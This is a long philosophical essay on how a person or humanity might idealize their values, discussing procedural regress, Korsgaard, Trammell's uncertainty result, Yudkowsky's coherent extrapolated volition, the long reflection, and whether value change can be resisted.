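Helen could answer that calm and consistency count because she trusts them. The procedure would then get its authority from her, which suits the idea that her values are her own. But she may trust consistency at her desk and imagination at a bedside. If she asks for the best procedure to resolve this conflict, she is like a committee that tries to settle a disagreement about voting rules by voting under the best rule. We might hope that she is already committed to some way of working out her values and just hasn't finished using it. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a definite plan. Their choices may depend on things as incidental as the weather or what they had for breakfast.

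It is also unclear why Helen's views about procedures should overrule her views about patients. Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and the same is true of a preference for consistency.

If Helen's present trust determines which procedure is right, she cannot be mistaken about it. Yet people do come to doubt procedures they have trusted. Suppose she discovers that her search for consistency would eventually lead her to give her dying mother no more time than any other patient. She might conclude that her devotion to her mother was a bias, or equally that the search was flawed. A man would also seem mistaken if he favoured a procedure that fixes his present beliefs at the outset, and so never learned that half of them are false. We naturally say that he would not favour it if he knew more, but that appeals to his idealized attitudes instead of his actual ones.

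### The procedure an idealized person would trust

On this option, the right procedure for Helen is the one she would choose if she were idealized. But we cannot say what she would choose until we know how to idealize her, and that was the original question.

One way to stop the regress is to accept any procedure that a person would choose after going through it. If P(V0) stands for the values that procedure P produces in someone who starts with values V0, then P is self-ratifying for that person when they would approve of P while holding P(V0).

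Carlsmith objects that self-ratification is too easy. Suppose someone brainwashes Helen until she wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The brainwasher can also convince her that the process showed her the truth. Even if he doesn't, she will probably approve of the process, because it produced a person devoted to making paperclips and she will think there should be more such people. If the brainwasher had chosen staples instead, the process would have ratified itself equally well. So procedures with incompatible results can pass the test, and passing it doesn't show whether the results have any connection with what Helen cared about before the brainwashing.

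Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a course taught Helen to value honesty by lying to her, she might end up condemning the course. She would then have some reason to reconsider what she had learned, though the lesson might still be sound.

Having other people check the procedure for brainwashing leads to a regress, because however many levels of checking there are, nobody has checked the last one. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step for a thousand years. Nobody checks the second ten, and there is no clear reason to stop at ten copies and a thousand years rather than a hundred copies or a billion years. He compares this to a game in which each player tries to name the largest number.

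A more modest proposal is to improve a person's thinking in small steps and let each improved version approve the next. This is sensible while the improvements are obvious, such as giving Helen a night's sleep and more than ten minutes to decide. After that, she has to make harder choices about what to improve, and the example of Gandhi's pills shows how far a person can go wrong by approving one step at a time.

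### Stopping without an argument

Perhaps Helen should just accept a starting point that she cannot justify further. The regress does not arise for a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a part of its software that fixes its goals. Anyone can read the robot's values from that part and then make the robot better informed without changing them. Humans have no such part, so they have to decide what to treat as fixed.

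Carlsmith ends up close to this position. He describes someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and who then gets full information. Under her rule, she should now do whatever she would do in her present situation. But that is whatever she decides she should do, so the rule doesn't help her decide. At some point she has to choose without looking for a standard to conform to. Carlsmith makes the same point to a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. The friend is free to reject that self, even if a procedure he considered ideal would produce it.

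An unargued starting point need not be arbitrary. Helen cannot prove that it is bad for Mr Doyle to be frightened, but she is surer of it than of any premise she could use to prove it. She also has a practical reason to stop, because she has only ten minutes and could use them all deciding how to think about the problem. But lack of time explains only why she should stop somewhere, not why she should stop at this belief. Arthur, the headmaster, would stop at his faith in firmness and feel just as sure.

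Some philosophers reply that at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. Christian Tarsney, for example, argues that a person's decision is justified if she is genuinely trying to do the right thing despite her uncertainty. She then needs no further theory about how to handle uncertainty about norms. This may be a good way to decide whether to blame Helen, but it is less useful for deciding which values are an improvement, since Arthur may have tried as hard as she did.

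### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath rejected the assumption that standards must rest on something more basic. In 1921 he compared people to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start again from the bottom. When they remove a beam, they have to replace it immediately, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. In time they may replace every part, but never all at once. Neurath was writing about knowledge, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later made the image famous.

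The image suggests that Helen can test any of her standards by relying on others. She uses consistency to correct her sympathy when she notices that she would resent being deceived as she proposes to deceive Mr Doyle. Next year she may use sympathy to correct her idea of consistency, if it has led her to treat a terrified patient and a calm one alike. The psychologist Keith Stanovich adds that people should later test the planks they once stood on. On this view, Helen never needs a final standard, because she never has to question all her standards at once. Watson's claim that people can criticize some of their values only from the standpoint of others has much the same structure.

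This describes moral thinking well, and it shows that a belief can be open to question and still be useful in the meantime. But sailors can tell when a plank is rotten because water comes in, whatever they think of the plank. It is harder to say what would show that a value is wrong. Helen might count a patient's complaint or a strong conviction about a particular case as evidence, but she has to decide which ones matter. Arthur hears boys crying and does not take it as a sign that anything is wrong with his values.

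Two crews could also rebuild the same ship differently, and both ships might float. Helen could become consistent by telling Mr Doyle the truth or by agreeing that surgeons may lie to her. She may also have to revise her rules for deciding when her views fit together, because those rules are planks too. On Neurath's picture, values don't need a foundation, but people who revise theirs carefully may still end up with different ones.

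### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to end the regress with something that nobody who acts could reject. Helen's practical identity as a doctor gives her a reason not to reveal a patient's secrets, but she can ask why it matters whether she lives up to it. Korsgaard admits that having a practical identity does not settle which one a person should have, and that someone might live by the law of an egoist or of a small group. She then argues roughly as follows:

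1. Because Helen can step back from her desires, she can act only on those that she treats as reasons.
2. She can treat a desire as a reason only if she has some conception of who she is that tells her what is worth doing.
3. She needs such a conception because she is human, which here means an animal that reflects.
4. If she asks whether it matters that such animals live up to their conceptions of themselves, she has to say yes, because otherwise she would have no reason to do anything.
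5. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act at all.

Helen cannot stop being human in this sense, as she could stop being a doctor. Korsgaard gives the example of a critic of liberalism who says that people need ties to particular communities. When he urges this on others, he is speaking as more than a member of his own community. He relies on a claim about what all human beings need, so he already treats being human as a source of reasons. Korsgaard says in a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

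The argument does not yet show that Helen must value Mr Doyle's humanity. Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone would only make Helen admit that his humanity gives *him* reasons. Korsgaard adds that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you cannot hear his words as mere noise. You realize that you would resent it and think your tormentor obliged to stop. You would think this simply because you are a person, and the stranger is one too, so you have to admit that you are obliged to stop.

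In his reply to Korsgaard, G. A. Cohen challenges the idea that people make the laws that bind them. Velleman's *Willing the Law* quotes his remark that there is "not much 'must'" in a requirement that a person can easily get rid of. If Helen forbids herself to deceive patients, she can presumably repeal the prohibition when Mrs Doyle begs her to. Korsgaard answers that Helen remains bound until she changes her mind, and that she cannot change it without a reason. Someone who gave up her principles at every new impulse would never really have made up her mind.

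Velleman doubts that this is enough, because on Korsgaard's account Helen's principles also determine what counts as a reason. She could adopt the principle that a wife's wishes justify an exception, and Mrs Doyle's request would then give her the reason she needs. He compares this to people allowing themselves to overeat because it is Tuesday. They have a general rule and may even keep to it, but they chose it to permit what they already wanted to do.

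Velleman thinks that a person's character and circumstances, which she can change only gradually, determine her reasons. If so, Helen cannot give herself a reason to lie just by adopting a new principle at the bedside. Her reasons are then stable, but they depend on facts about her that could have been different, so Arthur may have stable reasons too.

*Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard against Cohen's example of a gangster devoted to a code of strength and honour by arguing that the gangster has not reflected adequately. That may well be true, but it helps to end the regress only if we can define adequate reflection without assuming that it leads people to give up such codes. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes the related criticism that Korsgaard cannot justify the resources people use to assess their practical identities, and that without such a justification, making laws for oneself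 becomes arbitrary.

Korsgaard's argument seems strongest against someone who says that nothing matters but goes on making plans. Step 4 is open to doubt, because Helen could accept that being human makes it possible for her to have reasons without thinking that her humanity is valuable for its own sake. She also needs oxygen to act, but that does not make oxygen valuable for its own sake. Even if the argument works, it may not determine which procedure she should use, because she can value Mr Doyle's humanity either by telling him the truth or by sparing him three months of fear.

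### Two procedures that judge each other

Perhaps the different standards would agree if people applied them to one another often enough. Here is an invented illustration. Procedure A is consistency and procedure B is imagination, and each gives a verdict on how much weight both of them deserve. A gives itself a weight of 0.8 and gives B 0.2, while B gives A 0.4 and itself 0.6. Helen starts with some weight a on A and 1 − a on B, and uses these weights to average the two verdicts. Her new weight on A is

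0.8a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.4a.

If she starts with equal weights, A's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.64 and then to 0.656. If she starts by trusting only A, A's weight goes from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.72 and then to 0.688. Each round shrinks the gap between A's weight and 2/3 by 60%, so whatever weights she starts with, she approaches 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, where another round changes nothing.

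This improves on self-ratification because the result does not depend on how much Helen trusted each procedure to begin with. But it does depend on the procedures' verdicts. If each procedure assigns all the weight to itself, she keeps the weights she started with. If each assigns all the weight to the other, the weights swap forever, unless she started with half on each.

Modest procedures are also at a disadvantage. If A gives itself all the weight and B gives A just 0.01, then B loses 1% of its remaining weight every round, and its weight approaches zero. A procedure can therefore win by giving no weight to others. For the same reason, Arthur's belief in firmness would do well against Edith's willingness to listen.

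Helen also had to accept the rule of averaging the verdicts and repeating the process. Someone could ask why she should use that rule, so convergence reduces what she has to take for granted but doesn't eliminate it.

### Trammell on uncertainty at every level

The economist Philip Trammell proves a more general result about people who are uncertain which norms are correct. He focuses mainly on decision theories, which are rules for how to act when you do not know what will happen. A person may be unsure which decision theory is right, unsure how to act given that uncertainty, and so on without end.

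At the lowest level, an act has a value in each possible state of the world. At the next level, each decision theory says what the act is worth given those values and their probabilities. The theories may disagree, so at the level above that, each theory says what the act is worth given the disagreement. Trammell wants to know when all this leads to a single final value. He assumes that all the theories measure value on one common scale, on which the size of a difference is meaningful. For any finite set of acts, each act has a single final value if the person meets these conditions:

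- She gives positive probability to only a finite number of decision theories.
- Each theory is complete, which means that it assigns values to the acts whatever the possible values and probabilities at the level below.
- Each theory is continuous, which means that slight changes in the values at the level below lead to only slight changes in the values it assigns.
- She accepts the Dominance Principle. If no theory she takes seriously at some level values an act below x, and at least one values it above x, then its final value is above x. If none values it above x, and at least one values it below x, then its final value is below x.
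- She accepts the Analog Principle, according to which the same theory is correct at every level.

The Dominance Principle shrinks the range of possible values from both ends at each level. Continuity and the Analog Principle together ensure that the range shrinks to a single point.

In Trammell's example, an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The person gives a probability of one half to the theory that an act is worth its expected value, and one half to a cautious theory that takes the average of the expected value and the lowest possible value. The theories first value the act at 1/2 and 1/4. Applying them again to those two values gives 3/8 and 5/16, and each new level shrinks the gap to a quarter of its previous size. The values never become equal, but she can prove, without calculating every level, that both approach 1/3, so that is what the act is worth to her.

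Trammell also shows that continuity and the Analog Principle are unnecessary if the levels continue beyond all the finite ones. If a gap remains after levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, a further level can address what to do about it. The person must still accept the Dominance Principle and, at every level, give positive probability to only finitely many theories, all of them complete.

The Dominance Principle excludes what Trammell calls "stubborn" theories, such as the rule that an act is worth only its lowest possible value. He shows that even slight confidence in this rule can push an act's value toward zero. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and at every level a person is 99% confident in expected value and 1% confident in the stubborn rule. Even the expected-value theory then values the act at 0.99ⁿ after n levels. This falls below a half by the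 69th level and approaches zero, so a certain gain of 0.0001 is eventually the better choice. If the person also takes seriously the opposite rule, that an act is worth its highest possible value, the range of values the theories give the act never shrinks. Trammell says he cannot entirely rule out stubborn theories himself.

His result shows that a person can be uncertain at every level and still reach a definite answer, so the regress does not have to leave people with nothing to act on. But the result applies less easily to Helen, because she would have to measure honesty and comfort on one scale. The final value also depends on which theories a person takes seriously and how probable she thinks each one is, so Arthur and Edith could each satisfy every condition and still reach different answers about caning.

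### How much indeterminacy a practical standard can bear

If no procedure is uniquely right, what Helen would approve of under ideal conditions may sometimes be indeterminate. That is not always a serious problem. Carlsmith observes that some people are plainly bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair a person must lose to count as bald. He adds that people who disagree about which voting rule is best can still all reject a rule under which everyone loses horribly.

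Helen therefore has to settle which procedures count only as far as her decision depends on it. Suppose she thinks five procedures are defensible and is unsure about a sixth. If all six lead to the conclusion that a doctor who falsely diagnoses cancer to collect a fee for treating it acts wrongly, she can condemn him without deciding whether the sixth is defensible. But if three of the five support one answer about Mr Doyle, two support the other, and the sixth would make the split even, her doubt matters, and she should not claim that reflection supports one answer.

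How much agreement to require also depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. People may reasonably act on a divided verdict when they can easily change course. Arthur's school, for example, could try a year without the cane and start using it again if the results were bad. A decision that later generations cannot undo needs much wider agreement, because nobody will be able to correct it if it was made by the wrong procedure.

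Lukas Gloor argues that only people whose values are still unsettled have nothing to lose by trusting that careful procedures will agree. He is objecting to people who think this trust is safe because they will learn something important if the procedures agree, and if the procedures don't, no answer was better than any other. Gloor's concern is that someone with firm convictions may give up something they would have fought for in exchange for whatever a rather arbitrary procedure produces. Edith, for example, has little to gain by letting a doubtful procedure decide whether to beat children, though she might gain more by using one to decide how to divide her savings between two charities.

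Helen cannot wait for the procedures to give the same answer, but she can look for an option that both allow, such as asking Mr Doyle how much he wants to know about his illness. She would want her own surgeon to ask her this, and it lets Mr Doyle keep his fishing trip if he would rather not hear. However, he may guess from the question that he does not have an ulcer.

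## Proposals to extrapolate humanity's values

It is easier to ask one person how much they want to know than to consult a whole society about how its values should develop, especially if the answer depends on what people would think after learning much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having an AI system work out what people would want if they thought better. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would instead give people a very long time to think before they make choices they can't reverse.

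### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a goal for an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into the system, because he expected them to get some wrong. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a system and were afraid of making a mistake. They would never adopt his principles, so he looked for advice that he would also be willing to take from them.

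In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. The AI would estimate the volitions of everyone alive and act where they agree. The definition has eight clauses:

1. "Knew more": Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. "Thought faster": someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought. This clause also covers thinking more intelligently.
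3. "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. If he did, his old wish would horrify him, so his volition does not include the killing.
4. "Had grown up farther together": people change by living and arguing with one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.
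5. "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if people's later views depend on choices they have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open.
6. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI should act on wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose.
7. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the AI should take into account only the desires and traits that people would want it to.
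8. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": people's extrapolated wishes can rewrite the whole procedure or replace it with something else.

The first two clauses resemble full-information theories of what is good for a person. The third relies on second-order desires like Tom's wish to be rid of his distrust of immigrants.

### Letting people's wishes govern the extrapolation

The seventh clause makes the idealization procedure depend on higher-order values. Before working out what Tom wants done about immigration, the AI would ask whether he wants his distrust to count. He doesn't, so the AI would leave it out. The clause is meant to give meta-preferences the role that Franklin and colleagues called for.

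The extrapolation could easily become circular. The AI cannot ask how a person would define wisdom if they were wiser until it knows what "wiser" means for them. Yudkowsky's proposal, which he compares to climbing a mountain "from the foothills of your current self", is to begin by asking how the person would define wisdom if they merely knew more and thought faster. The AI would use that definition to extrapolate a wiser version of the person, then ask that version the same question.

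Tom's cousin, who trusts first impressions more than reflection, might object to the first step. The AI would have him learn more and think more before asking how he wanted to be extrapolated, and by then he might no longer trust first impressions. So programmers still have to choose a starting procedure, and that choice ends the regress of standards. Yudkowsky accepts this and allows that different starting procedures could lead to different results, each best by its own criterion. He says he would not mind which one people got as long as it was a good place to live. But a result's being best by its own criterion is only a weak reason to favor it, since the same would be true of the others.

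Extrapolation can also go so far that people no longer understand the result. Yudkowsky calls a volition distant if it would be hard to explain to the actual person, and he gives distant volitions more power to prevent things than to cause them. If there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, that would be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. By this rule, galaxy Joe could stop actual Joe from destroying a world of tiny mirrors but could not make him build one.

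The programmers could look at the result before letting the AI act on it, but Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to them. He considers a tolerant "Last Judge" who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. This protects people against a disastrous error, but it brings back the problem of judging an outcome without having gone through the arguments that lead to it.

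### When extrapolated wishes disagree

Yudkowsky's proposal considers how strong and clear a preference is, not just how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He expects many disagreements to shrink as people correct factual mistakes. He also expects hatreds to cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. If the wishes still don't cohere, the AI should leave the matter alone, call a programmer or shut down safely.

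Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal from an online reference site, says that if people all want the AI to save them from being killed but disagree about pizza toppings, it should save them and let them choose their own toppings. It also suggests that a minority who care strongly about animals could protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting animals. This might be enough to close the pig farms. The pigs would have no vote, because Arbital counts only living humans, but those humans could decide on reflection to include animals. A commenter there replies that other people could argue for including the dead or for giving the rich more weight, and that none of these rules is the obvious one to agree on.

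People might also agree on something terrible. If 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. In 2004 Yudkowsky refused to prevent this with a list of rights, saying that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it.

Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto the result for everyone. The AI would then try again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power. If that result were vetoed too, the AI would shut down. This seems sensible, but excluding some people's wishes is closer to steering the outcome than an off switch is.

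The method of bargaining can be dangerous too. In one method discussed on Arbital, a random person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Yudkowsky, in a note he added in 2023, credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in it. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, while the rest would create a heaven. If everyone else values heaven at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100, the expected value of failed negotiations to them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to accept an empty future, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell.

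Within two days of writing the original essay, and before publishing it, Yudkowsky decided that his rules for weighing wishes did not belong in the starting procedure, because people would find it too hard to change a rule of compromise if they had to compromise about changing it. The later account on Arbital still treats coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for builders who could align a superintelligence perfectly, but describes it as far too complicated for a first attempt, which it says should be an AI with a limited task. In the 2023 note, Yudkowsky says that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement it even if they had a long time to deliberate.

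### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord proposes that humanity first secure its survival and then take its time to "reflect upon what we truly desire". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* places this period of reflection between an initial stage, in which people greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a final one, in which they fulfil humanity's potential. Ord hopes people will reach a final answer about the best kind of future, but allows that they may never converge.

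*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the long reflection in more detail. He imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years before they settle other star systems or commit civilization to one plan. In another interview he suggests a million years. If civilization could last a billion years, 10,000 years would be like about seven hours in an eighty-year life. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences, while humans made the judgments or handed them over very gradually.

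An advantage over Yudkowsky's proposal is that people would go through the arguments themselves. But their values could also drift, since 10,000 years is about 400 generations and the decline in care for the sick took only fourteen generations. The pause prevents irreversible actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who eventually act will hold values that the people who began it would recognize.

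Much also depends on who sets the rules, and MacAskill leaves this open. He would commit people only to changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as more intelligence, better factual knowledge and a greater ability to empathize. Arthur, the headmaster, would reject greater empathy as softness, so even this cautious list isn't neutral. MacAskill also considers dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade, but he worries that many people would then miss the correct moral view, if there is one. Somebody would also have to stop impatient groups from leaving to settle space, and anyone with the power to do that for 10,000 years could probably also influence the debate.

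Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) says that almost nobody has described a good outcome after the arrival of superintelligence. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* explains "viatopia" as a state from which society can steer towards a good outcome, without anyone having to describe the ideal society first. It asks how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should share it, and which procedures should settle major decisions. MacAskill compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which established a way of deliberating rather than a particular outcome. The convention also shows the risk of this approach, since its delegates protected the slave trade.

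Lukas Gloor doubts that a promise of later reflection offers much to people who mainly want to prevent suffering. In a passage that MichaelA reprints, he argues that if careful, compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures. The greater danger, in his view, is that something goes wrong before they gain control, in which case the reflection would never happen.

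### Whether different people's reflection would converge

People's extrapolated wishes can guide an AI only as far as they agree, and a long reflection is more likely to lead to a common plan if people reach similar views. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the "Better Futures" series from the research organization Forethought, gives several reasons to doubt that people would.

People now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people who want to maximize pleasure and people who want to satisfy preferences will favor different things. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

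Forethought adds that people have not reflected very far yet, so their values may still diverge. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that nothing brings them back together, which is the point in dispute. Better information would reduce disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, and AI advisers could provide a lot of it.

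But people may not want to act on the conclusions of their own reflection. In Forethought's example, you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. In *Morality Is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to argue that only a small fraction of people suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out. He argues that competition for status within groups shapes most people's moral views and can push a group to extremes. If so, Carlsmith's trust in a ghostly self that has seen more of the world is unusual, and powerful AI advisers might mainly help people compete for status.

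Yudkowsky's seventh clause partly answers Dai, because people who would be ashamed that their morals came from a wish for status could have the AI leave that wish out of the extrapolation. The clause would not help with people who are proud of that wish, or who take their group's high standing as proof that the group is virtuous.

Forethought also argues that convergence is difficult whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it will not care to act on it. If there aren't, people must settle many details without a common guide. Two people who both conclude that only pleasure matters must still agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer should have them. They may also have reflected in different ways, for example by giving different weight to simple principles.

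These arguments are strongest against convergence on a single best future. Forethought needs agreement that precise because it holds that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People could agree to close the pig farms even if their values converged much less.

People whose values never converge could still bargain. Forethought imagines most people building a comfortable, familiar utopia in the Milky Way while a utilitarian minority gets the other galaxies, giving both groups nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings who have both. Similar views can be harder to reconcile. For example, one temple cannot satisfy two groups who worship different gods. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a wider division, between people who think a great future must stay recognizably human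 and people who think it must be radically different, and suggests that they might also find a compromise.

Bargaining also invites threats, as Cederborg's example shows. Taking all this into account, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its possible value. His earlier estimate was below 1%.

### Small differences under strong optimization

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could create a future worth almost nothing to us. An AI without our dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect experience forever. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning would not apply to two humans whose values differ slightly.

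The reasoning depends on how two sets of values can agree about ordinary options but not extreme ones. Suppose Nadia and Omar have ten units of effort to divide between bliss, B, and wisdom, W. Omar cares only about B. Nadia thinks each is worthless without the other, so she values a future at B × W. If circumstances keep both amounts between 4 and 6, Omar chooses 6 of bliss and 4 of wisdom. Nadia values this at 24, close to the 25 she gives her favourite, 5 of each. If Omar can choose any division, he puts all ten units into bliss, and Nadia values the result at 0.

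Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, Carlsmith would find their ideal future nearly worthless. Utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might feel the same way about one another's ideal futures. A person could even distrust their future self, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values.

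One reply is that people's values would converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. He takes the original argument as a reason to question its assumptions, not to conclude that only he can be trusted with the future. He thinks many people would do far better with it than an AI that wanted only paperclips.

Small differences in values are ruinous when one person neglects something that another considers essential, as in the illustration. If Nadia instead valued a future at 0.4B + 0.6W, Omar's choice would give her 4 out of a possible 6, a real loss but not a disaster. Small differences also matter less if nobody maximizes a single set of values. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want the AI to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. Bargaining could also help, since Nadia might persuade Omar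 to accept some wisdom in return for something he wants more.

### Extending concepts in a way that is ours

Some of these problems also arise for AI systems that do not govern the universe. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith considers how AI systems should apply human concepts to cases people have never faced. He compares this to the machine learning problem of handling examples unlike those a system was trained on.

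Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people might share values and still answer differently because they extend the concepts involved in different ways. Carlsmith thinks there may be no uniquely correct way to extend them, but that people might still care about doing it in a particular way because it is "ours". Someone can similarly want her grandchildren to speak Welsh without thinking that Welsh is more correct than Spanish. Such a preference is a higher-order value about how values change. On this view, an AI could reason without error and still extend our concepts in a way we would not want.

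Carlsmith wants AI systems to be both able and disposed to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, so he worries more about the disposition. If our way of extending concepts is unique to humans, teaching it to AI systems may be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

Manipulation is his main example. People agree that brainwashing is wrong but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric, and advanced AI systems may be able to predict and influence people far better than any advertiser can. A system designed to avoid manipulating someone may not be able to ask her where the line is, because the case is too complicated to explain or there is no time. It may also be able to get opposite answers from her by wording the question differently, as Alice's assistant could have done,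 so it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

Carlsmith does not think AI systems must share human concepts exactly. An AI with a slightly alien idea of honesty may still be honest in the cases that matter, and it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. He recommends training AI systems on good examples of people extending a principle to a new case, and studying how the systems change their views when they have a chance to reflect. The results are hard to judge because no experiment shows that someone has extended an ethical concept correctly.

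Anyone who proposes that an AI follow "our" values or philosophy also has to say who "we" are. Carlsmith grants that people may extend the same concepts differently even on reflection, and he treats whose philosophy an AI should follow as a parallel question to whose values it should serve. Tom and his cousin, for example, would each want an AI to extend the idea of fair hiring in his own way.

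## Whether approved change leaves the present anything to resist

People who ask an AI system to work out what they would want on reflection may dislike the answer. They may also dislike it when their descendants do the reflecting. Walter keeps pigs in close confinement and sees nothing wrong with it. He also believes that people should follow their principles to inconvenient conclusions, and he hopes his great-grandchildren will do this better than he does. Suppose he learns that they will compare pigs with dogs, find no difference that matters, and close the farm. Here is an argument that he has no ground for trying to prevent this:

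1. Walter's grounds for resisting a change in values must come from the values he holds now.
2. His present values include higher-order values about how values may change.
3. These higher-order values approve the change in his great-grandchildren.
4. So Walter has no ground to resist it.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because Walter's belief that his farm is acceptable is also one of his present values, and it counts against the change. The argument must also assume that once his higher-order values approve a change, his first-order values give him no reason to resist it.

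Someone who believes in moral facts may reject premise 1, because there could be a reason against closing the farm that Walter has never recognized. But Walter can't act on a reason he doesn't recognize, so premise 1 is true if a "ground" is something he could use in deciding what to do. On that reading, the argument shows at most that Walter has nothing to appeal to. It cannot show that closing the farm is right, since someone like Arthur, the headmaster who admired firmness, may approve of a change that ought to be resisted.

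Premise 2 is hard to dispute, although Walter's higher-order values may have nothing to say about many changes.

### When first-order values outweigh the approval

Walter's family has kept pigs for four generations, and every November the neighbours come to help make sausages. He thinks this is a good way to live. He may therefore judge, without confusion, that his great-grandchildren would gain something by being more consistent but lose more by giving up the farm. As Watson argued against Frankfurt, an attitude does not take priority over another just because it is about other attitudes.

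A defender of the argument can reply that Walter may already have taken the sausages into account when he approved the change. If he has considered everything he cares about and still thinks the change would be for the better, he has no value left to outweigh that judgment. This seems right, but it makes premise 3 much harder to establish. Walter's respect for consistency clearly favours closing the farm. To show that his values as a whole favour it, somebody would have to ask him about the farm, the neighbours and the four generations, and he might decide against closing it.

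Even if Walter says yes, he and his great-grandchildren still disagree about pigs. He can admire the way they reached their view and still think it mistaken, just as a teacher can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects. His approval also allows him to resist the change in some ways but not others. If he approves of their changing their minds through honest argument, somebody has to make the case for the farm, and he is well placed to do it. He could write it down and leave it with the deeds. But he could not consistently arrange for their schoolbooks to leave out anything that might lead them to compare pigs with dogs.

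### Approving a kind of change but not the result

A mother may promise to welcome whomever her son loves, then meet a man who is plainly stealing from him. She can object without breaking her promise, because she never meant it to cover thieves. Walter's hope for more consistent descendants may have unstated conditions too. If his great-grandchildren became consistent by deciding that dogs don't matter either, he could say this was never what he had in mind. Approving each of a series of small changes also doesn't commit him to approving the total change.

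But if Walter can withdraw his approval from any result he dislikes, that approval never committed him to anything. One way to tell which exceptions are fair is to ask which he would have made before he heard the result. He could easily have said "unless they stop caring about animals". He could also have said "unless they close my farm", but then he would not really want his descendants to follow their principles to inconvenient conclusions.

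### When the present disagrees with itself

Walter's sister Joan owns half the farm. She thinks that people should stay loyal to the work their parents left them, and that clever arguments are a common excuse for not doing so. She does not approve of what the great-grandchildren will do, either in general or in this case.

The argument can still apply to one person at a time. Perhaps Walter has no ground to resist the change, while Joan has one. But then it doesn't follow that "the present" has no ground, and a government that cites present values in favour of a change is siding with Walter against Joan. A vote could settle what they do with the farm, and Joan might accept the result as fair. But the vote would not give her Walter's values, so she would still have her own reason to vote against closing the farm next time.

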